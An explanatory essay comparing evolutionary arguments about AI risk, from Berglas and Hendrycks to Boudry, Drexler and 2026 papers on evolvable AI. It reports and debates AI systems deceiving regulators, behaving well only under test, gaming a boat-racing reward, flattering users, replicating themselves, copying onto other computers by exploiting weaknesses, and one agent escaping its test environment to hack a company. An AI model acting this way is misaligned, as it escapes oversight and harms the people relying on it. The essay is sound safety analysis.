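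Natural selection may, however, matter a good deal in predicting which minds will last. The critic who had pressed Berglas on goal stability pointed out that an AI that makes paperclips for only a nanosecond is no threat. To be dangerous, it has to keep its goal while it improves itself and gains power. A paperclip maximiser needs to keep its goal only until it has destroyed humanity, whereas an AI that protects people has to keep its goal for as long as there are people to protect. Slow drift is therefore a much greater problem for the hope of a protective AI, which Berglas rejects, than for the fear of a paperclip maximiser.

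## How close are later evolutionary arguments, and what do their critics say?

In 2023, eight years after Berglas's book, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made a similar argument in far more detail. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

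He calls an AI "selfish" if it spreads its own information at people's expense, whatever its motives. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any ill will, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats them both. By the same standard, an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly, even if it has no idea what a person is. This makes his conclusion less alarming than it sounds, because a good deal of ordinary automation already fits it. Further argument is needed to show that AIs will be selfish in more frightening ways, such as deceiving people and seizing power.

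### How competition could favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AIs goals along with constraints. One AI must never break the law, while another must only avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. People check the AIs' work carefully at first, but stop when months pass without a mistake. Armed forces face a harsher choice. Suppose a country's leaders think that giving AIs more control over weapons carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that refusing means certain defeat. They may accept the risk, even if losing control could kill everyone.

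AIs easily meet the three conditions for natural selection. Different users need different AIs, so there will be many kinds. New AIs resemble old ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs and data that worked. People also copy some AIs more than others. Hendrycks therefore considers evolution certain and asks only how intense it will be.

He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average amount of any trait changes from one generation to the next. He doesn't write it out, but a standard form is

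Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much its copies differ from it in that trait. The first term, which uses the covariance of w and z, measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term averages the changes during copying.

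A made-up example shows why both terms matter. Suppose half of all AI agents have lax constraints, and companies make 120 copies of lax agents for every 100 of strict ones. Selection alone raises the lax share from 50% to 54.5% in one round. But if developers fix one in ten of the new lax copies, the share falls to 49.1% and then settles at 40%. If they fix more than one in six, lax agents die out. The conditions for natural selection are the same in each case, so we cannot tell from them alone whether AIs will become more selfish or less.

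Hendrycks relies mostly on history as evidence for the direction of change. Deep Blue, the chess computer, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, beat typical human players after two hours, and could learn Go as well, but its reasons were much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that nobody had planned. At each step, developers gave up some understanding in return for performance. The trend is real, but it concerns how well people understand AIs, and an AI that is hard to understand isn't necessarily selfish.

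### Why altruism might not protect people

Natural selection also produces altruism. Vampire bats, for example, give blood to group members that have failed to feed. Hendrycks considers the usual explanations for altruism and finds that none gives AIs much reason to help people.

Animals may help those who can return the favour, but AIs far more capable than people would gain little from such an exchange. He notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. In the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when

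r × b > c

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the one who receives help and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but the correct version supports his conclusion.) People and AIs are not relatives in any useful sense, so r is close to zero. Competition between groups can favour kindness too, but mostly within the group. Chimpanzees cooperate with their own troop and attack others.

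The remaining hope is that intelligent machines will discover morality. This would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs act on them. Hendrycks doubts that all three conditions hold. For example, an AI that wanted to maximize pleasure in the world might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

Berglas argued that an AGI would lack the family ties that human love comes from. Hendrycks's version is bleaker because he allows that AIs may develop loyalty but expects them to be loyal to one another.

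### A comparison with Berglas

| | Berglas | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|
| What competes? | AIs and the software components they exchange | AI agents and the designs or behaviours that others copy from them |
| Who selects? | People at first, then competition for hardware | Companies, armed forces and customers under pressure from rivals, and later AIs too |
| When does natural selection begin? | When people lose control | It has already begun |
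| Must AIs want to survive? | Existence is their only final goal, though they need not choose it consciously | No, but some may come to value their own spread above everything |
| How do people lose? | AIs take the resources or remove people as a threat | People hand over work and decisions until nothing depends on them |
| What can people do? | Restrict hardware, a proposal he later gave up | Improve AIs' objectives, internal safety and institutions |

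The most important difference is timing. Berglas expects natural selection to take over after people lose control, whereas Hendrycks argues that competition makes people give up control, so his argument doesn't require an AI to escape confinement. He also sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection, since a manager who chooses a ruthless AI because a rival will otherwise win is acting under competitive pressure.

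Hendrycks comes closest to Berglas in a short passage on what he calls "fitness convergence". If AIs can edit their own values, some may decide to value only their own spread, and those that care about anything else will probably lose to them. This is nearly Berglas's existence goal, although Berglas thinks every agent has that goal and Hendrycks says only that AIs may come to have it. Hendrycks also remarks that a paperclip maximiser would do badly among AIs without such an obsession. Berglas makes the same point with his story about a paperclip maker that loses its goal. Both also expect conflict inside a single system. Hendrycks compares an AI's helpers to gut bacteria, which digest food for their host but multiply out of control when antibiotics kill their competitors.

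Hendrycks's bibliography lists 87 works, none of them by Berglas. It includes Omohundro, Bostrom and Dawkins, on whom Berglas also drew, and these shared sources could explain much of the resemblance. The general idea is much older. As Boudry notes, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule the world.

### What Hendrycks would do about it

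The first of Hendrycks's three kinds of countermeasure concerns objectives, meaning what developers reward an AI for during training. Objectives easily go wrong. An AI in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it kept circling the same three, crashing and catching fire, and outscored the boats that finished the course. Even a good objective might express only one view of what matters. Hendrycks suggests a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories and follows their vote. A theory that people think 40% likely to be true would get 40% of the delegates.

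The second kind is internal safety. An AI might behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when they detected an emissions test. Hendrycks wants tools for inspecting what happens inside a neural network, and a separate module, an "artificial conscience", that blocks harmful actions. He doubts that making AIs honest would be enough, since an AI could sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe.

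The third safeguard is institutions. Governments could regulate AI as strictly as aviation, and AIs could form a "Leviathan", a group that unites against any member trying to seize power. Such a group could defend people, who have no defenders in Berglas's account. But it would work only while no AI is stronger than all the others combined, and the group might turn on people.

Hendrycks expects AIs to evolve ways around each safeguard, but hopes that several together will hold. He advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and urges countries and companies to cooperate so that competition no longer forces their choices. If he is right that competition is the cause of the danger, cooperation is the most important of these proposals because it addresses that cause.

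### Are today's AIs more like domestic animals?

*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, accepts that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but points out that dog breeding does too. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from reproducing, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. The paper argues that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then predicts selfishness as if the selection were blind.

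They also argue that AI development differs from evolution in the wild because wild animals inherit small, random variations from their parents, while AI developers make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors. In their view, this tangles the lines of descent and leaves selection with less to act on. Berglas, by contrast, expected selection to act on whatever components AGIs swapped.

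Boudry and Friederich call an animal domestic if people control its reproduction. AI is domestic today by that test, since GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. But domestic AI is not necessarily safe, because an army could breed lethal AIs just as some people breed vicious dogs.

AIs would evolve like wild organisms only if they copied themselves without human permission and the copies varied and competed for resources such as computing time and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. Berglas also started by comparing AIs to domestic animals, but he thought this stage would end when AIs became clever enough. Boudry and Friederich think it can last as long as people keep control of which AIs reproduce.

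They disagree with Berglas even about what would follow a loss of control, arguing that superintelligent AIs would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to chance. But if several AIs each planned for themselves, they could still compete, and some could fail, as some companies go bankrupt despite careful planning. Planning would end natural selection among AIs only if one AI, or an agreement among all of them, controlled which AIs could reproduce.

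Hendrycks's best reply concerns the period before that, when competition may leave people little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness. Breeders, after all, produced tame animals without knowing about genes, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

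The aviation example is weaker than it looks. Airline passengers can die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. But a company whose AI deceives regulators may profit while the harm falls on other people, and its customers may never find out. In such cases regulation would have to supply the pressure for safety that airlines get from their customers. Hendrycks himself treats aviation as a success of regulation, noting that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years.

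### What training selects for

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, also compares AI development to breeding domestic animals. Boudry came across Drexler's essay only later and jokingly called their shared comparison "a case of convergent evolution".

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that evolution and training select for different things. An animal has to stay alive to reproduce, so evolution builds self-preservation into everything about it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it does its tasks better, and doesn't score the network on its own survival. Drexler adds that what people call one AI system may be dozens of models that work together briefly and then stop, with no lasting self to protect. He therefore expects AIs by default to respond to requests without pursuing aims of their own. He writes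 that learning to win a game does not teach a system to want to play it, which contradicts both Omohundro's account of the chess robot and Berglas's account of Deep Blue.

Drexler allows for exceptions, because language models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns in the right circumstances. Boudry and Friederich considered an AI that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it, and objected that such an AI must already be selfish. Imitating human text could provide that first trace of selfishness without any evolution, but the selfishness would still have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and removing it.

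Drexler describes training accurately, but people also choose among finished products. Hendrycks discusses Xiaoice, a Chinese companionship chatbot, and argues that people who depend on such an AI will resist switching it off even if it becomes dangerous. The AI can therefore last longer without wanting to. Drexler has a similar worry, that AIs may become so good at pleasing people that they damage human judgement, much as social media have done. Hendrycks would call such behaviour selfish and Drexler would not, but they disagree less on this point than their titles suggest.

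### Have AIs begun to evolve by themselves?

*Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control AIs' reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. These correspond closely to Berglas's two stages. Boudry replied in the same journal that the paper overstated how near the second stage was.

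In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding is risky enough, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare catastrophic failure. For instance, if a failure happens once in a million uses, ten thousand tests have a 99% chance of missing it. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2025), who reported that AI systems had replicated themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and by Air and colleagues (2026), who reported that language models had copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting weaknesses in them.

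These experiments weaken one of Boudry's reassurances, since AIs can now copy themselves, which a feral AI would need to do first. But copying alone does not meet the conditions for natural selection, and Müller and colleagues write that the copying so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". A reader also raised with Boudry an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That escape does not meet the conditions either, because it shows how AIs might leave human control but not how competition would then change them.

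Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, still denies that today's AIs have drives. When a moth's markings deceive a bird, the moth's genes spread. He argues that a language model in use gains nothing comparable from deceiving someone, because its future copies don't depend on the deception. That seems too strong, since if users prefer a flattering model to a truthful one, the flattering model's developers have a reason to make the next version flattering too. Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, his opponents want AI reproduction to stay under complete human control, so the two sides favour similar precautions.

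In replies to readers, Boudry offers computer viruses as a natural experiment. He says they have spread and constantly mutated since the 1980s but have never come close to taking over the internet. However, he and Friederich had written in *The Selfish Machine* that most computer viruses have no source of mutation. If that is right, viruses show that security experts can contain programs that copy themselves, but provide little evidence about programs that evolve.

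Digital organisms provide a better test. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves, with random errors, and competed for memory and processing time. The first program had 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. This supports Berglas's "use it or lose it", even though the programs had no desires. But Ray had built Tierra so that programs would evolve, and they did no work for people, so people had no reason to prefer one program to another.

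In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for a measurable point at which a deployed AI system counts as able to evolve. To test Berglas's prediction, researchers would also need to follow many generations of such systems to see whether the ones that spread had dropped their other goals.

### Would competition favour survival or intelligence?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, predicts that if AIs did begin to compete freely, they would come to value intelligence itself, whereas Berglas would expect them to value existence. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who held that selection turns the things agents seek as means, such as resources and greater ability, into ends. Claws help an animal in some environments, but intelligence helps in nearly all of them. A paperclip maximiser would also have to work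 out what a "paperclip" was each time its understanding of physics changed, which would slow it down.

That handicap may be tiny, since remembering what a paperclip is would presumably be easy for an AI that can redesign its own mind. Berglas's reasoning also creates a problem for the essay, because intelligence needs hardware and energy, and an AI that kept adding more than it needed to survive would be handicapped too. One commenter pointed to ants, which thrive without much intelligence, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete very clever ones. Tierra's parasites won in much the same way. The reply was that cleverer beings could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt, which is plausible if the cleverer beings survive long enough.

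The essay's author admits that an AI with a stupid goal might win early and prevent any further competition. The author argues that such an AI would still need great intelligence to keep control, but it could use that intelligence to protect its paperclips. One result that the author says would count against the theory is that increasingly capable models keep exactly the goals they were trained on while their understanding of the world changes. That would also count against Berglas's argument, because his paperclip makers can lose to a rival only if one of them first loses its goal.
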